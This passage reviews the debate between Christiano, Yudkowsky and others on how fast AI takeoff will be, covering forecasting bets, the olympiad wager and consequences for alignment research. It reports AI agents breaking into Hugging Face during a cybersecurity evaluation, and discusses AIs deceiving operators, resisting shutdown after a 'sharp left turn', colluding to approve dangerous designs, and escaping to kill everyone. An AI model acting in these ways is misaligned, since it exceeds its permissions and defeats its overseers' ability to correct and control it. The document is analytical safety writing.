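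Ngo's criticism has force because these concepts came without measurements. Nobody in 2021 could measure an AI's k, so the concept described what would happen above 1 but not how close any system was to that point. The concepts were also abstract enough that they could be fitted to GPT-3's broad but shallow abilities after the fact. When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again in October, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. He associated this view with Dario Amodei, one of the leaders of the GPT-3 project.

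Gradualists credit humanity's achievements to accumulated culture. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research, asked whether AGI would depend on that culture for at least a decade or quickly begin working directly from its own understanding of physics. An AI that needed human institutions would have to act through companies, courts and markets, and its effects would probably show up there before it could do without them.

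At the end of the forecasting discussion, Nate Soares identified what seems to be the deepest disagreement. Yudkowsky thought AGI still required large new insights, while Christiano thought it required only painstaking scaling. Shah's question about new physics and Cotra's about Kitty Hawk concern the same issue. The reactor calculation also depends on it, because the warning disappears only if a discovery makes k jump.

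This is a real crux, but "insight" needs a more exact definition before it can serve as a test. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, and the method greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. The idea was new, but it built on existing models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable system within months. Christiano's view allows for insights like that, while Yudkowsky's requires one that makes earlier systems largely irrelevant before competitors can copy it.

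## The 2021 conversations: the search for bets

Christiano wanted to settle the argument with forecasts. On 20 and 21 September 2021, he, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for an event in the next few years that Christiano expected and Yudkowsky did not, or the reverse. Christiano offered to bet on language model revenue, benchmark scores, wages, robotics or the price of computing power, and let Yudkowsky choose which. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know much about the period before the end.

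Christiano and Yudkowsky found so little to bet on because both expected most trends to continue for a while. Christiano planned to extrapolate every trend. Yudkowsky said he would also predict that Moore's Law would stay on trend for three years. He thought some trend would unexpectedly break upward but couldn't say which, and in 2015 he could not have named Go. He had not disagreed when superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Their investments didn't clearly distinguish their views either. Christiano had invested heavily in AI companies because he expected them to keep growing, but Yudkowsky believed that Soares, whose view was close to his own, had bought shares in them too.

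### Does a theory have to make ordinary predictions?

Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's repeated claim that reality surprises people who reason as Christiano does, not to Yudkowsky's uncertainty. He argued that if two methods give the same answer to every question before the end, neither can have a better record. He also found it strange that surface trends would hide one deep truth about AGI and no similar truths about anything else.

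Yudkowsky answered that trends look reliable mainly in hindsight. If the world went as he expected and anyone survived, somebody would draw a curve through the last three years of data and say that everything had been on trend. He also thought that 20,000 years ago, people who reasoned like Christiano would have dismissed the idea of hominids reaching the Moon. Christiano disagreed. He argued that culture was already accelerating by then, and that an observer could have expected enormous changes within tens of thousands of years.

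Yudkowsky took another example from the stock market. Shares connected with Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company, were swinging sharply that week, although he had read about its troubles several weeks earlier. If so many investors could not produce a smooth decline, he saw no reason to expect far-sighted firms to smooth out AI's effect on the economy. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a share price is a forecast, which should jump when news arrives. Investors could easily profit from a price that fell smoothly and predictably. The accuracy of a translation program, by contrast, improves only when somebody works on the program.

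Yudkowsky's better suggestion was a portfolio of bets. Since Christiano thought the world was orderly, he should be willing to offer long odds against trends breaking upward. Christiano was willing to bet if they could find a way to count the breaks, but they never drew up a list of trends. If they had listed 20, Christiano might have given each a 5% chance of breaking sharply upward and Yudkowsky 15%. If the trends were independent, the chance of at least three breaks would be 7.5% on Christiano's figures and 60% on Yudkowsky's, so that result would favour Yudkowsky by about eight to one. Trends in AI share many causes, so the real evidence would have been weaker, but it could still have been much stronger than the evidence from any single bet.

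A theory about AGI can be correct without improving ordinary forecasts for 2024, so Yudkowsky's reluctance to bet was not a fault in itself. But he also counted AlphaGo as a success for his way of thinking, though he had predicted it no better than the superforecasters had. Forecasters who spread their probability widely score better when something surprising happens, but they must score slightly worse each time nothing does. In the closing discussion of the series, published by MIRI in March 2022, Christiano said that he could use his own picture of the future to answer a much broader set of questions, although only with probabilities.

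### Cotra's attempts to separate them

Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky was more confident that powerful AI would come soon, and had made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on the world ending by 2030, so his view was not simply the vaguer of the two. She thought such a large difference between the views should show up somewhere earlier.

She asked whether AI would double or quadruple programmers' productivity before the end, and whether anyone would train a model with ten trillion parameters. Then she proposed a bet on the MATH benchmark. Christiano would forecast scores from how they rose with model size, and Yudkowsky could bet on a faster rise. She suggested using six tests if one was too noisy. Yudkowsky declined because with two years of data he wouldn't necessarily predict a break in the trend. He may have missed a good opportunity. By the following June, the best MATH score was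 far above what Steinhardt's forecasters had expected, though Christiano might have forecast a higher score than they did.

Yudkowsky did offer one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans, as he thought had happened between chess and Go. Christiano also expected such progress to take years rather than decades in the future, and offered to forecast how long AI would need to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an olympiad medallist. Yudkowsky worried that somebody would collect the data and find that the times were shrinking, and that Christiano would then just extrapolate the trend.

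Cotra came closest to the underlying difference when she asked how long an AI would need to foom without human help. She suggested that, for Yudkowsky, this time would drop from infinity to something fairly short, while for Christiano it would first become finite but very long, and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. They could not use it for a bet, because he thought nobody would build a system that improved itself too slowly to be useful.

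She also asked Yudkowsky what would change for him if humans had overtaken chimpanzees mainly by growing larger brains. He said that would be a very different world and would affect his view of takeoff. Elephant brains are three to four times as heavy as human brains, and he thought that if size were enough, elephants or the large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. Christiano believed that size was the main difference between humans and chimpanzees. He replied that birds get more intelligence out of less energy than primates do, so evolution clearly doesn't adopt every physically possible improvement.

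The argument about brains at least suggested watching whether models like GPT-3 would stop improving with size and need a new design. Yudkowsky would count this as evidence that humans, too, differ from chimpanzees in more than size. Christiano expected GPT-3's weaknesses to disappear with more layers and perhaps a different training objective. To define a "large" change of design, he listed some possible changes for Yudkowsky to classify. Yudkowsky counted so many as large that Christiano concluded such changes were already happening more than once a year, which left nothing to bet on. Yudkowsky answered that finding a big change that works is much harder than trying one.

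They did name some observations that would favour one view over the other, but most of them would come late.

| Observation before any catastrophe | Favours |
|---|---|
| A company prepares to build factories that copy themselves, including their mines and chips | Christiano |
| Spending on a single AGI project passes $50 billion (weak evidence) or approaches $10 trillion (perhaps 20 to 1) | Christiano |
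| AI looks very clever but adds little economic value | Yudkowsky |
| Results break sharply away from the trend linking a model's size to its performance | Yudkowsky |

According to MIRI, they discussed concrete predictions again from 22 to 24 September. In November they were still looking for a disagreement they could test.

### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to gradualism in a new paper, and he and Christiano argued about it for two days. The paper described EfficientZero, a descendant of DeepMind's MuZero that learned each Atari game from 100,000 steps of play, or about two hours. DeepMind had trained MuZero on 200 million frames. Measured against human players, EfficientZero's mean score was 2.7 times the previous best for that amount of data, and its median score was 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was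 "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of current AI. He considered this line of research the closest to AGI and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

MuZero's learned model of a game gets feedback on only a few quantities, such as the reward. EfficientZero also predicts its next internal state and compares the prediction with the state it computes from the next frame. This gives it feedback on at least a few hundred numbers at each step. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, found the idea so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind hadn't already tried it.

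Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the useful measure was how much more data an older method would need to reach the same level. Gwern estimated about four times as much. Christiano guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the best method of a year earlier, which had itself been a fourfold improvement on its predecessor. Gains of 4, 2 and 4 times in successive years would not break the trend.

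Christiano also thought that few people had tried. A much smaller academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little data, and combining that group's prediction method with MuZero's planning was a natural next step that required a lot of programming. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, he would have given a new project only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress.

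Yudkowsky suspected that this protected Christiano's view from contrary evidence. If a jump in a small, unprofitable field didn't count against it, then smooth graphs from other unprofitable fields shouldn't count in its favour. The research that leads to AGI might also happen in a neglected field. The complaint was fair, and Christiano accepted that his forecast depended on AGI coming from a field even more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. He said that a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

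Karnofsky asked whether Yudkowsky had meant that a fourfold gain would refute Christiano. Yudkowsky said he had first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold, and that fourfold over two years was normal for software. DeepMind published similar work immediately after the discussion. A friend at DeepMind also told Barnes that the company had tried the idea before it was focusing on data efficiency, and had seen no benefit. On 26 November Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won a "Bayes point". The size of the gain remained uncertain, because Gwern had estimated it by extending a line on a published graph, and the paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured it systematically.

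Yudkowsky added that even jerky progress looks slow almost all the time. He expected Christiano to win a little in most weeks and lose a larger amount once every year or two. For example, if Yudkowsky gave a jump a 4% chance in any month and Christiano gave it 1%, one jump would cancel Christiano's gains from about 45 quiet months.

He also no longer thought the end was likely to begin with a tenfold gain. In his revised scenario, Google publishes what looks like a 20% improvement, which happens to make continuous learning from experience work for the first time in another project. Such an event could easily fail to show up on a benchmark like the Atari one, so EfficientZero is a better test of Christiano's view than of Yudkowsky's.

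### Forecasts for 2024 and arguments about the past

On 4 November Yudkowsky also asked for forecasts for 2024. Christiano's median forecast was that machine translation would be about as good as an above-average bilingual person typing a translation as fast as possible while listening. He gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of achieving full self-driving. If Tesla failed, he thought its rival Waymo had a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities.

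These forecasts did fairly well. By the end of 2024, language models translated fluently between major languages, Tesla's cars still needed a driver to supervise them, and Waymo carried paying passengers in only a few cities. But the forecasts give little help in deciding between the two men's views, because Yudkowsky also thought good translation was within reach and would earn its makers little, and he gave no figures for cars.

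Yudkowsky then suggested looking for a disagreement about the past, where they could check the facts. He imagined an investor in fast animals who copies every successful competitor. That investor would have studied falcons and ignored humans until humans were about to build cars. He thought companies might likewise ignore the kind of AI that leads to AGI, because it would make poor products until very late.

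Christiano answered that the analogy left out research. A mediocre AGI might be a bad robot but still extremely valuable for designing robots and better AI, so it would attract investment years before it could take over. This is a strong reply if a mediocre AGI can do useful research. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to replace robot designers would arrive only when the world was ending or had already ended.

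### The olympiad forecast

The search produced one clear wager, on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems. In November 2021 the forecast on the website Metaculus was about 8%. Yudkowsky put the chance at twice that, and Christiano first put it at 4%. After looking through ten past contests, Christiano realised that solving four problems was enough for gold more often than he had thought, and wrote that "maybe" he would go to 8%.

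In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the International Mathematical Olympiad's time limits. He listed his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Yudkowsky had worded his prediction more loosely, as a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

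Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky gave no figure. The hardest problem would normally be the sixth, but it would be the third if the sixth was geometry, or if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra.

Both men's figures for gold were probably low compared with those of others who followed the field. One commenter under the post guessed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and another gave 30%.

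In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. They solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants solved, but took up to three days on some problems. They didn't solve the third problem, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra.

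OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Each company's system solved the first five problems, scoring 35 points, and missed the sixth, a combinatorics problem about placing rectangular tiles on a large grid. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, and the olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

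The two versions of the wording caused some confusion. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wanted to count only an AI built before the contest, because that was his prediction. The market later resolved to yes, and a commenter under Christiano's post reports that he confirmed it. His forecast about the hardest problem held up, since the leading systems missed the problem his rule picked out in both 2024 and 2025.

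### What the gold medals tested

Probabilities of 16% and 8% give a ratio of two to one, as in the earlier AlphaGo example. By Bayes' rule, a reader who had trusted the two men equally should again end up only 67% confident in Yudkowsky's view. If no AI had won gold, the reader's confidence in Christiano's view should have risen from 50% to just 52%.

Even 67% may be too high. Christiano had said that an AI good enough for gold would have perhaps a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might put this at 50%. On those figures, the probability of gold with at least one missed problem was 0.08 × 0.8 = 6.4% for Christiano and 0.16 × 0.5 = 8% for Yudkowsky. Someone who had given the two views equal odds would then move only to 56% for Yudkowsky's. This is a rough check, because Yudkowsky never confirmed the 50%.

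Before the bet was settled, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he explained why the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, had attracted little investment and was not worth much money, so his view allowed for surprises there.

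The medals are therefore better evidence about how fast progress was than about whether it was discontinuous. Christiano underestimated the speed. But the results show neither a huge leap nor a single leader, since the best score rose from 28 to 35 in a year and two competing companies announced the same score within days of each other. The change of method gives some support to Yudkowsky's distrust of trends. The 2024 systems were specialised programs that worked in a formal mathematical language, and a year later general language models did better by writing ordinary proofs. Yet language models were by then one of the most crowded fields in AI, and Christiano had expected important advances to come from crowded fields.

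## What each view implied for safety work in 2022

AI safety researchers had to choose projects before any bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky was settled. The right choice depended on whether they would have weaker systems to learn from and to help with the work, or would have to get their methods right on the first try. Several posts in 2022 examined what this meant for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend.

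### Who would do the research

In April 2022 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that he had only just appreciated how much takeoff speed changes safety work. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, he argued that in a fast takeoff, the risk of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022. The people already worried about it would therefore do most of the research and should try to solve the technical problem themselves. In a slow takeoff, companies would run into many of the same problems in their products and employ far more people to fix them, so the people already worried should work out what the companies would neglect.

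This changed how Shlegeris saw proposals such as debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers to help a human judge. He had thought of them as inventions, but now expected companies to use simple versions anyway. The useful contribution, in his view, was to find where such methods would stop working.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, had earlier argued for concentrating on fast takeoff, because much less safety work would be done before one, so each addition would matter more. Suppose 100 people work on the problem before a fast takeoff and 10,000 before a slow one. One more person adds 1% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. Even if the chance of a fast takeoff is only one in ten, the expected addition is about eleven times larger for the fast case. But the calculation assumes that 1% more effort is equally useful in both cases. It also leaves out Shlegeris's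 advice, since someone who picks a neglected problem may be one of ten people working on it rather than one of 10,000.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of more than forty points. He set a low standard for success and would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought researchers could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries.

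MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, says developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive a failure on that try to learn from it. They also have a deadline, because Yudkowsky expected five other projects to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and a cautious company that built only harmless systems would not stop them.

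Yudkowsky doubted that weaker systems would reveal enough of the problems that stronger ones would have. Developers have to train an AI under safe conditions and then rely on its behaviour under dangerous ones. Some problems may not arise until the AI could overpower its operators, and others may arise after it has learned to deceive them. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, roughly half of the problems come after it. Researchers could try to provoke these problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked on a much stronger system.

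Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers must get the critical try right, but he thought they could learn how from earlier experiments and failures. He thought Yudkowsky often confused the need to succeed on that try with an inability to learn beforehand. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems won't matter, and if they succeed, they can observe those problems too. He also thought developers wouldn't need to make one large leap from safe training to dangerous use, because they would keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increased.

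The reply about deception is valid, but researchers would need to know that they had succeeded. Suppose a system has 20 independent flaws, any of which would be fatal. If tests on weaker systems have a 90% chance of finding each flaw, they have a 12% chance of finding all 20. If the chance for each flaw is 99%, the chance of finding all 20 is 82%. Rehearsals could therefore help a great deal or only a little, and neither man had a way to estimate how many flaws they would miss.

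Christiano conceded that companies could probably sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific problem much less.

### Could weaker AI help?

Yudkowsky believed that somebody would have to use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", an act powerful enough to prevent every other project from building a dangerous AGI. His example, which he did not recommend, was destroying all the world's GPUs. He argued that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do anything comparable, and that people couldn't check a stronger AI's plan because the plan would depend on facts they didn't know.

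Christiano thought the search for a single act was a mistake. He argued that aligned systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He added that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

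Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally doesn't change which finishes first. If alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI needs five, doubling both rates cuts those times to five years and two and a half. In this example, AI would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as capabilities for alignment to finish first. Christiano acknowledged that AI assistance did not make the problem go away. He claimed only that recursive self-improvement need not leave safety research behind. Alignment may also be an exception to his rule about checking, because a proposed method could pass every test on a weak system and fail on a strong one.

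### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), described a failure that he thought most research ignored. At some point a team's AI would generalise far beyond its training, but its good behaviour would not generalise with its abilities. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without being explicitly trained to do the most impressive things it could do. Soares called this the "sharp left turn". Such a turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

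His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and hunger and sexual desire did that well. When humans became able to reason about genes, they kept those desires rather than making the spread of their genes their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI to follow instructions, to let operators remove it from video games, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI's training in accurate reasoning still works, but its training to accept being shut down fails. He argued that this happens because many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, while nothing similar pushes an AI towards its developers' aims. An AI can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, and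 avoiding shutdown helps with most goals.

An obvious objection is that natural selection had no foresight and developers do. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison. If people had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expected them to keep these traits across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might fail to ensure this far outside that range. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a motive, while language models learn a lot about human values from text. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave this as a reason to expect them to be easier to align. Soares would answer that understanding what people want is not the same as wanting it. He had said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him.

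That makes his view hard to test, as he admitted. He expected sceptics to remain sceptical until it was too late, because he thought most of the evidence they would get was already available. A better theory of intelligence could change his mind, and so might some advances in ability without a sharp turn, but he could not say in advance which ones. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda's reply, *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, is more hopeful. Warning is most plausible where an AI's accuracy on single steps improves well before it can complete a whole task.

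Steven Byrnes's later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy each side imagines the AI having. This distinction helps because people can correct a closely supervised system as it meets new situations, but not one that learns and acts mostly by itself. Byrnes still ends up mostly pessimistic.

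### Systems in between

Jan Kulveit, another safety researcher, thought many of these arguments rested on a deeper intuition about whether AI progress is continuous. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), he compared a true step in capability with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. People who expect a step divide AI into weak systems, which can neither kill anyone nor solve alignment, and strong ones, which could do both. On a slope there are also systems in between, including some that try to deceive people but do it badly. Developers could test for deception throughout training and stop when the scores began to rise. Kulveit thought discontinuity was an important part of thirteen points in *AGI Ruin*.

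A commenter made a strong case that many of those points require only that AI become able to kill everyone before it becomes able to help people prevent such an AI. That order creates a dangerous period even if progress is smooth. Also, no safe test can give an AI a real opportunity to kill everyone, so its first such opportunity must come in actual use.

The same commenter expected the last stretch to take a year or two, and thought people would waste it because easy fixes would fail and competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit saw a decent chance of stopping near human level, especially if a small disaster had already frightened people. He preferred to aim for a world in which no single AI could ever kill everyone. The commenter doubted that defenders could achieve this, since they would have to block plagues, attacks on power grids and many other threats while obeying laws that an escaped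 AI could ignore.

The argument resumed in 2025 over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, objected that humans would not have to align a superintelligence unaided, because they would first align a system slightly below AGI, then use it to help align the next, and so on. One reply cited the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because cold had stiffened some rubber seals. The temperature had changed gradually, but the seals either held the gas in or didn't. MacAskill's plan has the same weakness if one badly aligned system can pass its tests and then help train its successors.

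### Many systems, and the case for starting soon

Gradual progress also creates a problem that a fast takeoff avoids. A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay pointed out that making an AI safe probably makes it less capable. In a fast takeoff, the first safe AI faces only human opponents and has to prevent unsafe ones from being built. In a slow takeoff, safe systems must stay safe while competing with unsafe ones already in use. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier. He warned against preparing a separate plan for each simple scenario, because reality would probably be messier than any of them.

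Having many systems might help if they could check one another. Yudkowsky thought sufficiently intelligent AIs would cooperate with each other and exclude humans. For example, an AI inspecting another's dangerous design might approve it in return for a share of the proceeds. Christiano answered that developers needn't rely on the AIs' incentives, because they could train systems to find convincing objections to each other's proposals. That could work while people can still judge the objections.

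By 2023 the leaders of OpenAI were using the gradualist view to justify moving quickly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that many people there thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs the reasoning without fully endorsing it. The argument is that a slow takeoff gives people more time with powerful but manageable systems, and that it is more likely if AGI comes soon, because only a few, mostly cautious Western companies need to coordinate and there is less unused computing power to enable a sudden jump. A month of research during takeoff is also supposed to be worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study the relevant systems.

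One commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. He still favoured acceleration, and illustrated why with two equally likely worlds. In the first, acceleration cuts the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, it raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without. He invented these numbers, and in choosing them he assumed what he had to prove, that acceleration helps greatly in the second world.

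Another commenter estimated that a six-month pause would take away about three months later on, when development resumed with more hardware available. On that estimate, a pause is worthwhile unless later months are more than twice as valuable as earlier ones. A third commenter thought later months were ten times as valuable for alignment. The case for starting soon depends on this ratio, which nobody had measured, and on companies using the later months for safety.

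### How people and governments reacted

Christiano had expected a slow takeoff to alarm people before decisive systems arrived and to give policymakers some time to respond. By 2022, however, he expected no clear consensus, and perhaps no "fire alarm", before AI posed a serious risk each year, and the response to Covid-19 had made him less confident that humanity would rise to the challenge. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that governments would not prepare, coordinate or otherwise engage competently. A good example of the kind of warning Christiano had expected came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. AI companies, including OpenAI, paused some of their work in response.

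Yudkowsky can point out that the companies themselves decided when to stop and resume. The White House accord with AI companies that followed in September is voluntary, so the companies still make those decisions. Christiano was right that weaker systems could fail in public and change what companies do, which is hard to reconcile with a world that gets no chance to practice. Yudkowsky's forecast has been more accurate about governments, but Christiano had come to share much of that pessimism, so the official response gives little reason to prefer either's view of takeoff.

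## How individuals and safety communities changed their views

Christiano's loss of confidence in governments was one of several changes of mind during the dispute. Some people gave a new answer to the same question about takeoff. Others kept their belief but argued for it differently, or gave a new number because they had changed their definition of "fast". The table lists the main statements and what changed in each case.

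| Date | Who | Position | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 debate | Yudkowsky | Above 10% for a sudden takeoff by one hand-coded AI, argued mainly from self-improvement | Starting point |
| 2008 debate | Hanson | Below 1% for the same event | Starting point |
| October 2017 | Yudkowsky | Very rapid gains don't require self-improvement | Belief |
| February 2018 | Christiano | 30% for a fast takeoff by the doubling test | Starting point |
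| 2019 | Hanson | AlphaGo was a lump, but in line with seventy years of computing | One case conceded |
| 2020 | Ngo | Slightly more weight on a very fast takeoff | Belief |
| September 2021 | Yudkowsky | Deep learning generalised earlier and faster than he had argued | Belief |
| September 2021 | Shulman | An intelligence explosion within a year of broadly human-level AI, after weaker AI has already produced great value | No change stated |
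| Late 2021 | Kokotajlo | 70% for a fast takeoff in the ordinary sense, 85% by the doubling test | Definition |
| Late 2021 | Christiano | Still about 30% by the doubling test, and 10 to 20% for something like Yudkowsky's scenario | None on the first figure |
| 2022 | Soares | Self-improvement matters less to the argument than it used to | Mostly emphasis |
| About 2023 | Christiano | 40 to 50% by the doubling test, below 10% for abrupt scenarios | Belief |
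| June 2023 | Alexander | "Slow takeoff" is a misleading name | Terminology |

### Yudkowsky and MIRI

In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that "most of my argument for FOOM" in the debate with Hanson had been about self-improvement. Because of AlphaGo Zero, he now thought very rapid gains were possible without it. He still regarded self-improvement, and the jump in generality between other primates and humans, as the more important parts of his case, but he thought the debate had started to turn in his favor before either was involved.

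He went further on 18 September 2021, in a comment on some notes by Jaan Tallinn. Deep learning in the 2010s, he wrote, had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He then separated two claims that his earlier writing had tended to combine. He was confident that an AI well above John von Neumann's level, with access to its own code and the ability to test changes to it, would improve itself until it was superintelligent. He was much less sure how quickly AI would improve before that point, while developers were only adding computing power and training time. He called this earlier period a "slide", which might or might not bring a system to that point.

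Yudkowsky kept recursive self-improvement in his account of AI takeoff but moved it to a later stage, and he stopped relying on it to explain how AI would first become dangerous.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger answered people who took MIRI's old interest in the subject as a sign of poor reasoning. Ngo had made this criticism in the 2021 conversations, and Soares had recently argued about it three times. Soares agreed that, before the rise of deep learning, Yudkowsky's best guess for how AGI would arrive had been a "seed AI", a program that understands its own source code. But he thought MIRI had talked about self-improvement so much mainly because it had been arguing with people like Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law to continue at its usual pace even after AI could do AI research. He described a list of theses that MIRI published in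 2013 as a list of the main things Kurzweil's followers were getting wrong.

On this account, MIRI mostly changed its emphasis, since it had less reason to attack Kurzweil's position once fewer people held it. That may well be true of MIRI's writing as a whole. It fits the debate with Hanson less well, because Hanson did not share Kurzweil's view and Yudkowsky said that self-improvement had made up most of his own argument in that debate.

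Soares reported changing his mind on one point, and now thought developers might stumble into an AGI with extraordinary abilities before it had done much to improve itself. A critic replied that sceptics would have expected this all along. The critic argued that AI had improved at programming about as fast as at other work, and saw no reason to expect it to be much better than human researchers at AI research before it could do most other things.

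Yudkowsky's way of judging the dispute also drew a complaint. He had suggested that if dramatic things happened even before self-improvement, Hanson's doubts were even more mistaken. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that his case for a local takeoff also rested on claims about how easily fairly simple algorithms could improve on human brains, and that AlphaGo and its successors were evidence for those claims. This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's view of intelligence, but a forecaster who gets the direction right for partly the wrong reason should get only partial credit.

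Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Its argument rests largely on developers growing AI systems they don't understand, and much less on an AI rewriting itself in a feedback loop.

Researchers are studying self-improvement again. METR (2026) published a note by two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They wrote that AI capabilities had grown rapidly for five years and that they wanted to know whether to expect an acceleration. They were writing for themselves rather than for METR as a whole.

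### What Hanson conceded

Hanson conceded individual cases but kept his general view. He accepted that a small team can make a large advance in a single product, and that AlphaGo had been an unusually large single advance. But in 2023 he still thought one project could outgrow the rest of the world only under a rare combination of conditions.

Hanson had also said that two large advances in AI in a row would shift his view. GPT-3 appeared less than three years after AlphaGo Zero, so one could argue that this condition was met. But Christiano and Barnett saw GPT-3 as the continuation of a trend, and someone who agrees with them would say that the second advance has not yet happened.

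### Christiano's two probabilities

Christiano published his essay on 24 February 2018. He later recalled that at the time he gave a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, as defined by the doubling test. In a comment after the 2021 conversations, he gave the same figure and put the crazier kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined at "maybe 10-20%".

Christiano had said that he chose the threshold so that a fast takeoff would have no plausible historical precedent. In that exchange, someone reminded him that AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents around the time of the agricultural revolution. He agreed that he had been wrong, though he suspected that later estimates of prehistoric output would make those accelerations look more gradual.

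By about 2023, Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40 or 50%. (The comment giving this estimate refers to the 30% forecast as the writer's own, which identifies him as Christiano, and it puts the revenue of general AI systems in the billions of dollars, which fits 2023.) He wrote that almost all of this probability now lay in worlds "quite close to the proposed boundary", so the change was a smaller concession to Yudkowsky than it appears. His probability for abrupt scenarios had kept falling and was below 10%, depending on the definition.

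In 2021, if his 30% included the extreme scenarios, about 10 to 20 percentage points were left for takeoffs that were fast but not extreme. By 2023 that remainder was more than 30 points. He had become more confident that growth would be quick and less inclined to expect a sudden leap. In the simple model where AI output is added to human output, his near-boundary cases are those where AI output grows slightly more than threefold each year instead of slightly less, a difference few people would notice while living through it.

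He expected takeoff to be slower than that model implied, because people and AI working together would produce more than the sum of what each could alone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one form of this effect, in which AI learns short tasks well before long ones, would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. Someone replied that the effect was small enough to ignore.

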